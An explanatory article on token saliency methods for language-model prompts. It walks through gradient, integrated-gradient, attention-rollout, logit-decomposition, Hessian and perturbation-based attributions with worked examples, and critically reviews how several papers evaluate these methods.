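# Token saliency in language-model prompts, and how token swaps and random scores test it

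## What does a saliency score say about a token in a prompt?

Researchers use token saliency methods to explain the output of a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and other chatbots. Given a prompt and the word that the model produced next, a saliency method gives each token, or piece of the prompt, a number for how much it contributed to that prediction. The number is called a saliency score or an attribution. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) write that a token with a higher score "supposedly" contributed more. Their caution makes sense because somebody chose the formula that produces the score, and different formulas can rank the same words differently.

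*Unveiling and Manipulating Prompt Influence in Large Language Models* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model continues the prompt "The movies about Galileo" with "were". The correct verb is "were" rather than "was" because "movies" is plural, but the model's output may not have depended on that word. Saliency scores are supposed to determine whether it did.

### From a prompt to the next word

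A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, a Mindful Modeler newsletter post, gives the example of the name "Krusty Krab", which is split into the four tokens "Kr", "usty", "Kr" and "ab". Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, and GPT-5's has about 200,000. For simplicity, we treat the Galileo prompt as four tokens, one per word.

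For each token the model retrieves an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. A stack of layers then updates these lists and mixes in information from other positions. The result at the last position is the hidden state, y in the notation of Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*. Multiplying y by a large matrix W gives z = Wy, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These raw scores are the logits. A function named softmax turns them into probabilities:

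p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

Here v is the token in question and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to one. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. The software picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

Most chatbots of this kind have a decoder-only design, in which the computation at each position uses only the token there and the tokens before it. The model produces a distribution over the next token at every position, so a single pass over the Galileo prompt yields a prediction for what follows "The", another for what follows "The movies", and so on up to the full prompt. Only the last distribution determines the new word, but Feng and colleagues base a saliency method on the earlier ones.

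### The four choices behind a score

A token's saliency score depends on the prompt, the output being explained, the quantity used to measure that output, and what the method compares the token with. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives a similar breakdown of 26 explanation methods that remove parts of the input. It defines each method by how it removes a feature, which model behaviour it measures, and how it summarizes the effects of many removals as one number per feature.

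An example with invented numbers shows how much the choices matter. Suppose a model can output only "were", "was" or "planets". After "The movies about Galileo", their logits are 3, 1 and 0, which softmax converts to probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. We then edit the prompt in three ways, one at a time.

- Put "movie" in place of "movies". The logits become 1, 3 and 0.
- Put "the" in place of "Galileo", so that the prompt ends in "about the" and a noun has to follow. The logits become 0, −2 and 3.
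- Put "Newton" in place of "Galileo". Every logit drops by one, to 2, 0 and −1.

Let the score of the edited token be the value under the original prompt minus the value under the edited prompt.

| Edit | Logit of "were" | Probability of "were" | Log-probability of "were" | Logit of "were" minus logit of "was" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "movies" → "movie" | 2 | 0.73 | 2.00 | 4 |
| "Galileo" → "the" | 3 | 0.80 | 2.89 | 0 |
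| "Galileo" → "Newton" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The table supports both the claim that "Galileo" is the most important word in the prompt and the claim that it does not matter at all, and its arithmetic is correct.

The target token, the one whose prediction needs explaining, is "were", and the alternative token is "was". The last column is about why the model prefers "were" to "was", while the other three are about why it predicts "were" at all. No verb fits after "about the", so having "Galileo" there does a great deal to make "were" possible. It does just as much for "was", so the contrast is zero.

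Yin and Neubig report the same pattern in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, for the prompt "Can you stop the dog from" and the prediction "barking". Asking only why the model predicted "barking" usually gives the top score to the token right before the prediction, here "from", which requires a verb ending in "-ing". Asking why it predicted "barking" rather than "crying" raises the score of "dog", and asking why "barking" rather than "walking" raises the score of "stop". Without an alternative token, the scores combine evidence about grammar, number and meaning. The choice of alternative determines which part of that evidence the scores show.

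The output being explained can also be larger than one token. Liu and colleagues score tokens for their influence on the logit of one word, on the whole next-token distribution, or on the model's confidence, meaning how sharply the distribution peaks. They argue that the whole distribution suits translation better because many phrasings are acceptable, so choosing one word's logit to explain is arbitrary. For a full answer, *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) adds up the log-probabilities of all the answer's tokens and explains the total. The alternative is to compute a separate set of scores for each output token, but the number of scores grows quickly. Mindful Modeler counts 48 for an eight-token prompt and a six-token answer.

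The choice of quantity matters, as the "Newton" row shows. That edit lowers every logit by the same amount and leaves every probability unchanged. Lerma and Lucas (2023) give the short derivation in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* Adding t to every logit multiplies each term in the numerator and denominator of the softmax formula by exp(t), which cancels. An input that shifts all logits equally therefore has no effect on the model's predictions, but it can still get a large logit-based score. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) shows that adding the same function of the input to every logit can give the logits' gradients (their rates of change with the input) almost any pattern without changing the model's predictions.

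Comparing two tokens avoids this particular problem. Both probabilities have the same denominator, so

log p(were) − log p(was) = z_were − z_was

and any shift common to all logits drops out.

Probabilities also have a weakness, because they flatten out near 0 and 1. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) gives the example of a rise from 99% to 99.9999%. The log-probability rises by only 0.01, but the odds go from 99:1 to about 1,000,000:1, which is a big change in the logits. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) adds that logits can reveal parts of a model that push an answer down, even when the answer's probability is already too close to zero to show the effect. But probabilities have a common scale, which makes different models easier to compare.

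The choice also changes which tokens look important in real models. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes experiments on GPT-2 XL that overwrite the model's internal values at one token position at a time and record how its recall of a fact changes. The last token of the fact's subject stood out more when recall was measured by probability than by logit difference. Lerma and Lucas mostly favor probabilities, except for methods whose gradients vanish when the model is nearly certain. That seems a fair default for the plain question, but the logit difference is better suited to a contrast between two words.

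A saliency score also depends on what the method compares the token with. The contribution of "movies" in "The movies about Galileo" is undefined until someone specifies what would be there instead. Deleting the word leaves "The about Galileo", which is not English. Replacing it with "movie" changes the noun from plural to singular and little else. Replacing it with "books" keeps the plural, so a model that follows English grammar would still prefer "were" to "was", and "movies" would score close to zero on that contrast.

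Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, make this point about a model's internal values, and it also applies to prompts. Their example is "The Colosseum is in", which the model should complete with "Rome". Comparing it with "The Louvre is in" shows how the model handles the landmark, while comparing it with an Italian version shows how the model handles the language. Neither comparison shows how the model handles what the two prompts have in common. Mindful Modeler notes the same trade-off for place names. Swapping one for another keeps the sentence natural, but the scores then mean something different from scores based on deletion.

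Comparing a token with nothing at all is reasonable for some models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes Steerling, a model trained to fill in masked tokens. The mask appeared constantly during training, so its embedding came to represent "no information at this position". Models that only predict the next token have no such embedding. For them, an embedding of zeros or a padding token is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in their training, so a change in the output may reflect the unfamiliar input as much as the loss of the word.

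Another approach defines absence through probability. Covert and colleagues argue that the only way to remove a feature consistently with the standard axioms of probability is to average over the values it could take given the remaining features. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) has a related definition, in which a token is absent once the information it adds to the probability of the response is removed. Defining absence this way is neater than using a blank, but it is still only one of several possible comparisons. In "The ___ about Galileo", the average would include both singular and plural nouns. If the model follows the grammar, the score for "movies" would therefore be smaller than in a direct comparison with "movie".

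The prompt is the easiest of the four choices to overlook. A token's saliency score applies only to the prompt it was computed in, not to the same word in other prompts. In "The director of the movies about Galileo", the correct verb is "was", and "movies" is now a distraction.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Even when all four choices are stated, a score can be good in two very different ways. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call these plausibility and faithfulness in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what led the model to its output.

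The Galileo prompt shows how easily a plausible explanation can be mistaken for one that reflects what the model used. Feng and colleagues display several methods' scores for "were" over "was" and report that only their own method singles out "movies", which they count as correct on linguistic grounds. Agreement with grammar makes the explanation plausible, but testing whether this model relied on "movies" would require changing the word and measuring how the probabilities of "were" and "was" respond.

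Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model reached its output would not need an explanation. They don't accept usefulness as a substitute either. A system could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights contain nothing about what the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heat-map of scores as a set of claims about which words mattered, and such claims can be tested. They also regard faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any summary of a large model loses something and a critic can always find an input on which it fails.

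Even a faithful score shows only which inputs a model used, not how it processed them. The course notes in Bau Lab's *Week 7* make this distinction and leave the processing to other techniques, such as tracing circuits of components inside the network. Suppose "movies" drives the choice of "were". The model might be identifying the grammatical subject and matching the verb to it, or it might be reacting to any plural noun nearby. The scores for the Galileo prompt can't distinguish these explanations, but testing the model on "The movie about the planets" would.

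### Two meanings of token swapping

Testing a score usually means changing something and checking what follows, and two quite different changes go by the name of token swapping.

Prompt-token replacement changes the model's input to test whether its output depends on the tokens with high saliency scores. In their main test, Feng and colleagues replace a share of the prompt's tokens with a space, in order of saliency, and track the probability of the target token relative to the alternative.

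The target-alternative swap exchanges the roles of the two output tokens and recomputes the scores, without changing the prompt. The question "why 'were' and not 'was'?" becomes "why 'was' and not 'were'?" With the invented numbers above, the contrastive score of "movies" goes from 4 to −4, while the model's output for the prompt stays the same. Feng and colleagues call this operation "token swapping" in a follow-up experiment where they use the scores to choose which prompt token to overwrite. The swap only affects which token they choose, and they edit the prompt afterwards.

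The same experiment includes a random-saliency baseline, which replaces the method's scores with random numbers and keeps every other step the same. The baseline is meant to show how much of a result depends on which tokens the method chose, rather than on editing tokens at all.

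## How are tokens scored from gradients and attention?

Editing each token in turn and rerunning the model is a slow way to get saliency scores, since a 1,000-token prompt takes 1,000 runs. Gradient methods estimate the effect of every token from one forward and one backward pass through the network. Attention weights take even less computation, because the model produces them anyway.

### Gradients, with and without an alternative

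Write q(y) for the model's output for token y, such as its logit, and x_i for the embedding of the prompt's i-th token. The gradient g(x_i) is a list as long as the embedding. Each entry is the rate at which the target token's output changes when the matching entry of the embedding changes. Yin and Neubig set out two common ways to reduce this list to one score. The gradient norm adds up the absolute values of the entries:

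S(x_i) = Σ_k |g_k(x_i)|

Gradient times input multiplies each entry by the matching embedding entry and then adds:

S(x_i) = Σ_k g_k(x_i) · x_ik

The gradient norm measures how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in a token's embedding, in any direction. Gradient times input estimates how much the output would drop if the embedding were set to zero. The estimate would be exact if the output depended linearly on the embedding, but a language model is far from linear, so the score relies on the assumption that the gradient at the actual prompt still holds far from it. This is a strong assumption for text, because tokens are discrete, and even replacing "movies" with "movie" changes the embedding by more than a tiny amount.

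To explain a preference between two tokens, Yin and Neubig take the gradient of the difference between their outputs:

g*(x_i) = ∇ [q(target) − q(alternative)]

g* then replaces g in either formula, and the calculation still takes only one backward pass. As an invented example, suppose "movies" has the embedding (1, 2), and the gradients are (3, 1) for the logit of "were" and (1, −1) for the logit of "was".

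| Question | Gradient | Gradient norm | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why "were"? | (3, 1) | 4 | 5 |
| Why "was"? | (1, −1) | 2 | −1 |
| Why "were" and not "was"? | (2, 2) | 4 | 6 |
| Why "was" and not "were"? | (−2, −2) | 4 | −6 |

Swapping the target and the alternative reverses the sign of every entry in g*. Gradient times input therefore goes from 6 to −6, while the gradient norm stays at 4 because it uses absolute values. This follows from the algebra alone, so it would also hold for an untrained model. The norm can show that "movies" affects the choice of verb, but not which verb the word favors. This is one reason Yin and Neubig left the norm out of their experiment with human readers.

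Both methods are fast. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) timed them on movie reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Each took 0.63 seconds per review, while a method that zeroes token representations one by one took 45 seconds.

### Integrated gradients

A gradient can be zero even though the input matters, which is called saturation. For example, the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, rises with slope 1 until x = 1 and then stays flat at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the gradient norm and gradient times input are both 0, yet setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

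Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, deals with this by collecting gradients along a straight line from a starting point x′, the baseline, to the actual input x:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα

If the baseline in the example is 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so its average is 1/2. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the full change in the output.

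Integrated gradients satisfies completeness, which means that the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′). *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that completeness gives the size and sign of a score a definite meaning. But completeness fixes only the total. For f = x₁ · x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), integrated gradients gives each input a score of 1/2. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 would also add up to 1, so the even split needs some other justification.

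The scores also depend heavily on the baseline. In the saturation example, the score is 2 when the baseline is −1 and 0 when it is 1. All of these scores satisfy completeness, and each is right for its own comparison. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* suggests an embedding of zeros as the baseline for text and notes that most networks have some baseline where the prediction is close to zero. For a contrast between two words, it is worth checking that the logit difference at the baseline is close to zero. If the model already prefers "was" by one logit when every embedding is zero, the scores measure the change from that preference and add up to one more than the actual logit difference. Bau Lab lists average embeddings and random text as other possible baselines.

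Another weakness is that the points along the line are blends of embeddings that don't correspond to any word. Bau Lab describes a 2024 variant, UDIG, that uses a curved path to stay closer to the embeddings of real words.

Software approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of points and computes a gradient at each one. Bau Lab says this usually takes about 50 to 300 passes. Huang and Chan used only 16 points, and the method still took 6.45 seconds per review, ten times as long as a plain gradient. Completeness provides a quick way to check whether enough points were used, by comparing the sum of the scores with the actual change in output.

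### Attention weights and rollout

Attention is the part of a language model that moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads. For the last position, a head computes a query vector q, and for every position i it computes a key k_i and a value v_i. The head's output is a weighted sum of the values:

o = Σ_i λ_i v_i, with λ_i = softmax(q · k_i / √d)

Here d is the dimension of the vectors. The weights λ_i are positive and add up to one, so they look like ready-made saliency scores.

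Attention weights are a weak guide to a token's importance because they leave out what the value vector contains. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.8 on "The" and 0.2 on "movies". If the value from "The" has no effect on the logit difference between "were" and "was", while the value from "movies" would add 5 at full weight, their contributions are 0 and 1, so attention ranks the two tokens in the wrong order. The weights are also the same whichever output token we want to explain. Beyond the first layer, the vector at the position of "movies" already contains information from earlier tokens, so the weight on that position doesn't measure attention to that word alone.

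According to Bau Lab's summary, a 2019 study by Jain and Wallace found that attention weights often did not correlate with gradient-based importance, and that very different sets of weights could produce the same prediction.

Attention rollout, from *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), addresses the mixing between positions. It has to account for the residual connection, which carries each position's vector forward and adds the attention output to it. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) gives the usual formula. At each layer, average the attention matrices over the heads to get Ā, then combine the result with the identity matrix I:

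Â = 0.5 · Ā + 0.5 · I

Multiplying these matrices across all layers gives the rollout. For example, with two layers and the prompt "The movies about Galileo", "Galileo" might put 0.6 of its attention on "about" and 0.4 on itself in the second layer. In the first layer, "about" splits its attention equally between "movies" and itself, and "Galileo" attends only to itself. After the adjustment, the link from "Galileo" to "about" is 0.3 and the link from "about" to "movies" is 0.25. "Movies" therefore gets a score of 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075, even though "Galileo" never attends to it directly. "About" gets 0.225 and "Galileo" gets 0.7.

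Rollout takes little compute, an amount that grows with the number of layers times the square of the prompt length. The same 2020 paper proposes attention flow, which treats the attention weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow from each token. Its compute grows with the square of the number of layers times the fourth power of the prompt length, so it is impractical for long prompts.

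The formula assumes that information mixes in proportion to attention and that the residual connection always counts for half. It has no term for the values or for the MLPs, the blocks between attention layers that process each position separately. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) notes that rollout describes propagation through attention rather than exactly how the hidden states change.

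A more basic problem with using rollout to explain a particular next word is that its formula doesn't include the target token. Each prompt token gets the same score whether the target is "were" or "was", so the contrast between the two targets is zero for every token. *AtMan* (2023) describes a workaround that appends the target to the prompt and counts only the attention from its position. On a question-answering dataset, this workaround reached an average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the paper's own method, which changes the attention weights and measures the effect.

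### Dividing up the logit

Instead of asking how far attention spreads, we can ask what each position adds to the logit. The layers of the model all add their outputs to a running total, the residual stream, and the logit is a linear function of the final total (once we treat the scaling in the normalization step as fixed). Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, use this to write the logit of a word w as a sum:

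logit(w) = MLP updates + attention updates + starting embedding's part

Attention adds up weighted value vectors, one from each position, so each attention update can be split by position. This shows how much the vector at each position raises or lowers the logit in each layer.

ALTI-Logit then gets from positions to tokens by using an earlier technique, ALTI, to estimate what share of each intermediate vector came from each prompt token. Like rollout, ALTI multiplies these shares across layers. In the paper's example, two vectors add 10 and 4 logits to the prediction "time". The token "upon" makes up half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, so its score is 10 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/4 = 6 logits.

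This method is a clear improvement on rollout for our purposes because it takes the value vectors into account and its scores are signed and depend on the target. The contrastive score is the target's score minus the alternative's, so swapping the two reverses its sign. The method needs no gradients, but it requires computing each position's contribution to every later position in every layer.

The decomposition is exact only as far as the intermediate vectors. Calculating each token's share of those vectors requires assuming that tokens mix linearly. The token scores also include only the attention updates and omit what the MLPs add directly to the logit at the last position, so they generally don't add up to the logit. Ferrando and colleagues found that the scores matched grammatical evidence better than gradient scores did, but this doesn't show that they account for the whole prediction.

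Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the logit backward layer by layer, including through the MLPs. At a linear layer, each input receives a share of the output's relevance proportional to what it added to the output. For example, if two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to an output of 4 that has a relevance of 8, they receive 6 and 2. At an activation function such as ReLU, the relevance passes through unchanged. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes the underlying principle of conservation, which requires the relevances in every layer to add up to the logit.

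Attention needs special rules because it multiplies weights by values, and both depend on the prompt. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, has rules for this product and for the softmax. A variant named CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) gives the efficient form of the calculation:

R(x) = x ⊙ ∇̃z

Here ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, z is the output to explain, and ∇̃ is a gradient with altered derivatives at the nonlinear steps. So AttnLRP is gradient times input with a modified backward pass, and it takes about as much compute as the unmodified method.

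Choosing a rule for modifying the backward pass is a matter of judgement. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, object that different rules give different scores and that there is no basis for deciding which rule is better. In their tests on GPT-2, they used prompts such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", where the answer is "Alice", and scored the second "Bob" for its effect on the logit of "Bob" relative to "Alice". That token received 2.1% of the total positive credit under AttnLRP and 26.2% under CP-LRP.

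The saturation example has the same problem. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) equals min(x, 1). If a network computes min(x, 1) as a single activation, the relevance passes through it and x = 2 gets a score of 1. If the network computes it as 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the ReLU outputs 0 and so gets no relevance. All the relevance goes to the constant 1, and x gets a score of 0. Integrated gradients from a baseline of 0 gives 1 in both cases, because it depends only on the function, not on how the network computes it.

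Chen and colleagues propose an alternative, UNPACK, which holds attention patterns and neuron activations at their actual values while tracing credit back. It has some arbitrary settings of its own, such as splitting a head's credit equally among queries, keys and values, but the results were stable across the settings tested.

### Grad-ELLM

Huang and Chan introduced Grad-ELLM in 2026 as a way to combine attention with gradients. It starts from the attention output o at the last position. The gradient of the target's logit with respect to each entry, or channel, of o gives a channel weight w_c. The score of token i in one layer is then

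H_i = ReLU(Σ_c w_c · λ_i · v_ic)

The method sums H_i over several layers and rescales the result. Unlike raw attention, the score also depends on the values and the target. Suppose two channels have weights 2 and −1, and two tokens each get attention of 0.5. A token with the value (1, 0) gets a score of 1. A token with the value (0, 2) lowers the logit by 1, so the ReLU sets its score to 0.

That ReLU discards useful information. Grad-ELLM shows which tokens supported the target but not which ones opposed it. Huang and Chan explain a single logit, but their formula would also work with a logit difference. With a logit difference, exchanging the target and the alternative in the example would change the scores from 1 and 0 to 0 and 1, whereas gradient-times-input scores would only change sign.

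Huang and Chan also replace the softmax attention weights. They rescale the similarities between query and keys so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Similarities of 10, 8 and 0 would give softmax weights of about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.00, but the rescaled weights are 1, 0.8 and 0. Huang and Chan want to highlight tokens that resemble the attended one and probably contain similar information, but the scores no longer describe the computation the model performed. In a test on Llama that deleted tokens in order of their scores, the original softmax weights did better, at 0.284 against 0.269. On Mistral, the other model, the two kinds of weights performed practically equally.

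Grad-ELLM also credits the whole value at a position to the token at that position. Ferrando and colleagues introduced ALTI-Logit to avoid this simplification.

The main experiments test Grad-ELLM on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using five datasets of reviews, questions and open-ended text. The tests blank out token embeddings at random, with probabilities that depend on the tokens' scores, and measure how much the next-token distribution changes. When high-scoring tokens were removed, Grad-ELLM had the best average on both models. It scored 0.919 on one, against 0.887 for the runner-up, and 0.520 on the other, against 0.517. Random scores reached 0.499 on that second model. When high-scoring tokens were kept, Grad-ELLM came seventh out of nine on both models.

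I would not read much into Grad-ELLM's first places. The 0.919 comes largely from one dataset, BoolQ, where the numbers are several times larger than on the others. Averaged over the other four datasets, raw attention beats Grad-ELLM, 0.57 to 0.55. Huang and Chan also chose the number of layers separately for each dataset and model, using the same measures they report, while most of the competing methods ran with default settings. That tuning could easily account for a lead of 0.003.

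Grad-ELLM's speed is more convincing. It took 0.32 seconds per review on Llama, almost the same as reading off the attention weights and half as long as gradient-times-input.

### HETA

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, go beyond the gradient to second derivatives, which measure how the slope itself changes. For f(x) = x² at x = 0, the gradient is 0 but the second derivative is 2, so it registers that moving x in either direction would change the output. The Hessian is the matrix of all such derivatives. HETA combines it with two other quantities:

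score(i) = M_i · (β · S_i + γ · I_i)

- M_i is a gate based on attention rollout, weighted by the size of the value vectors. The gates of all tokens add up to one.
- S_i is the curvature term. It measures the size of the second derivatives of the target's log-probability with respect to token i's embedding.
- I_i is the information term. It measures how much the next-token distribution changes after masking token i, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ_v p(v) · log[p(v) / p_masked(v)].

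The weights β and γ both default to 0.5. The full Hessian is too large to compute. For 512 tokens with embeddings of 4,096 numbers, it would have over four trillion entries. HETA instead multiplies parts of it by random vectors of +1s and −1s and uses the results to estimate the magnitude of those parts.

None of the three quantities can be negative, so HETA does not show whether a token supports or opposes the target. Only the curvature term depends on which token is the target, because the gate comes from attention and the information term compares whole distributions. A contrastive version could use the curvature of the log-probability difference between the target and an alternative. But exchanging the two would reverse the derivatives' signs without changing their sizes, so HETA's scores would stay the same, as the gradient norm does.

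Pramanik and colleagues use saturation to motivate the Hessian, but their argument has a gap. In their example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) at (0, 0), the gradient and the integrated gradients from (−1, −1) are both zero, even though raising x₁ to 2.1 would increase the output. But the output is 0 at both ends of the integration path, so integrated gradients has no change to divide up. More importantly, the second derivatives at (0, 0) are also zero, so the Hessian misses the effect too. Smooth functions have a similar problem. For log(1 + exp(z)), which they also mention, the slope and the curvature at z = −10 are both about 0.00005.

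Curvature could still help with interactions between tokens, such as "not" and "good" in a review. In the product x₁ · x₂, the second derivative with respect to either input alone is zero, and only the mixed derivative captures the interaction. But the estimator in HETA's main formula uses only the second derivatives within each token's own embedding, so it omits the mixed derivatives between tokens.

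HETA's reported results are nonetheless strong. Pramanik and colleagues tested four models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. On GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, HETA scored 10.3 on a measure of soft comprehensiveness, using a dataset of long-range word associations. The next-best method scored 2.05, and ReAGent, a replacement-based method, scored 1.68. HETA also came first on paragraphs constructed to contain known evidence.

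The size of that lead depends on the measure. The comprehensiveness test blanks out each token with a probability taken from its score, so a method with higher average scores blanks out more of the prompt. Huang and Chan showed that this distorts comparisons and corrected for it in their own tests, but HETA's results use the uncorrected version. On an ordinary deletion test with the same model and dataset, HETA scored 0.60 and ReAGent 0.57, a lead of about 5% instead of sixfold.

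A more direct experiment overwrote internal values at high-scoring tokens and measured the drop in the target's log-probability. On GPT-J, the rank correlation between scores and these drops was 0.78 for HETA, 0.49 for attention rollout and 0.41 for plain gradients. Without the gate, HETA's correlation fell to 0.53.

Replacing the Hessian with squared gradients lowered HETA's deletion score from 0.61 to 0.52, which suggests that second-order information contributes to its performance. In another comparison, averaged over four models, Pramanik and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time and measured how well the scores picked out the tokens that support an answer. The full method reached 0.81. Accuracy fell least, to 0.72, without the Hessian, which gives HETA its name. It fell to 0.69 without the information term and 0.64 without the gate.

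The paper reports that HETA takes 455 seconds to process 1,000 prompts on one A100 graphics processor, whether the prompts have 512 or 1,024 tokens. Masking each token of a 512-token prompt separately takes 512 passes through the model. For GPT-J, that is about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations, or ten seconds at the processor's peak speed, yet the reported time is less than half a second per prompt. Unless the code takes a large shortcut that is missing from the paper's algorithm, HETA must be considerably slower than reported.

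## How are tokens scored by changing the input or the attention?

Perturbation methods change a token and measure how the output responds, instead of estimating the response from a gradient. The simplest of them, leave-one-out, removes one token at a time:

score(i) = v(N) − v(N without i)

Here N is the full set of n prompt tokens, and v is a measure of the output, such as the target's probability or its logit difference from the alternative. The method calls the model n + 1 times, once for the full prompt and once for each removal.

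Leave-one-out fails when tokens are redundant. In "The two movies about Galileo", either "two" or "movies" is enough to show that the subject is plural. Suppose v is 1 if the model prefers "were" to "was" and 0 otherwise, and that the model prefers "were" whenever either word is present. Removing just one of the words leaves v at 1, so leave-one-out gives both a score of 0, although removing them together would change which verb the model prefers.

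In *XPROMPT*, Chang, Cao and colleagues (2024) describe the same problem for the prompt "Write a story about the doctor and his patient". A model can guess from "patient" that the story involves a doctor, and from "doctor" that it involves a patient, so removing just one of these words changes the response little. They expect leave-one-out to pick "his" as the most important word.

### Shapley values

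The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. For a prompt, the tokens are the players. Start with no tokens, add them one at a time in a random order, and record how much v rises when each one arrives. A token's Shapley value is its average rise over all possible orders. *Genshin* (2024), which uses Shapley values to explain text classifiers, gives the equivalent formula over subsets:

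φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of tokens that does not include i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the tokens in S come before i.

In the Galileo example, only the order of "two" and "movies" matters. Whichever comes first raises v from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each word comes first in half of the orders, so each gets a score of 1/2. The scores add up to the total change, as they do for integrated gradients.

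The Shapley value loses different information. If the model preferred "were" only when both words were present, the word added second would get all the credit, and each word would again average 1/2 across the two orders.

| The model prefers "were" if it sees | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| at least one of the two words | 0 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| both words | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

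The Shapley value shows that the words matter, but not whether the model could do without one of them. Leave-one-out tests this directly but can fail to show that the words matter, which is a good reason to compute both.

Computing exact Shapley values requires the model's output for all 2ⁿ subsets of a prompt's n tokens. That is 32 subsets for five tokens, about a million for 20 and about 10¹⁵ for 50, so in practice researchers use a sample of the subsets.

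*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) samples subsets of tokens to explain a chatbot's whole response. It deletes some tokens, runs the model on the rest, and compares the response with the one to the full prompt. Its v is the cosine similarity between the two responses' TF-IDF vectors, which count the words in a text and give less weight to common ones. The method only needs the text of the responses, so it works on closed models. But it measures shared wording, so a response that gives the same answer in other words gets a low similarity.

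TokenSHAP always includes the n prompts with a single token missing, then adds random subsets. A token's score is the average similarity when the token is present minus the average when it is absent. If the sample includes every subset, this score is the Banzhaf value from game theory, which weights all subsets equally, and not the Shapley value that the method's name suggests. For example, if an output requires token A and at least one of B and C, the Shapley values of A, B and C are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, but the differences of averages, rescaled to add up to one, are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5.

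The number of random subsets matters more. Without any, each token is absent from only one edited prompt, and TokenSHAP ranks the tokens exactly as leave-one-out does. "Two" and "movies" would both score zero again. The published pseudocode caps the total number of subsets at n, which leaves no room for random ones. That must be a mistake, since Horovicz and Goldshmidt report results for many sample sizes. There, extra subsets only began to improve the match with the full calculation once the sample reached about 40% of all subsets, or about 420,000 responses for a 20-token prompt.

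The main experiment on TokenSHAP inserts random words into prompts and checks whether they get lower scores than the original words. The average gap was 0.033 for TokenSHAP and 0.017 for random scores. Random scores should have no gap on average, so noise in the experiment can produce a gap about half as large as TokenSHAP's.

### Replacing tokens with another model's guesses

To avoid the unnatural prompts that deletion produces, ReAGent, from Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, fills the gaps with plausible words. The words come from RoBERTa, an older language model trained to fill in blanks. The method starts with random scores and repeats these steps:

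1. Pick 30% of the prompt's tokens at random and replace them with RoBERTa's guesses.
2. Measure Δp, the drop in the target's probability.
3. Add log[(1 + Δp) / (1 − Δp)] to the running total of every replaced token, and subtract it from the total of every other token.
4. Turn the totals into positive scores that add up to one, using softmax.
5. Replace the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores. Stop if the target is still among the model's top three predictions.

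If the target's probability falls from 0.8 to 0.2, for example, Δp is 0.6 and each replaced token gains log 4, or about 1.39. A single round can't show which of the replaced tokens caused the drop, but over many rounds, the tokens whose replacement coincides with the largest average drops get the highest totals.

Replacing several tokens at once also helps with redundancy. In a long prompt, about 9% of the rounds would replace both "two" and "movies", and the resulting drop would raise both tokens' scores. But RoBERTa can undo this advantage by predicting another plural noun or the original word. ReAGent would then correctly show that the exact word "movies" makes little difference, but its plural ending could still matter.

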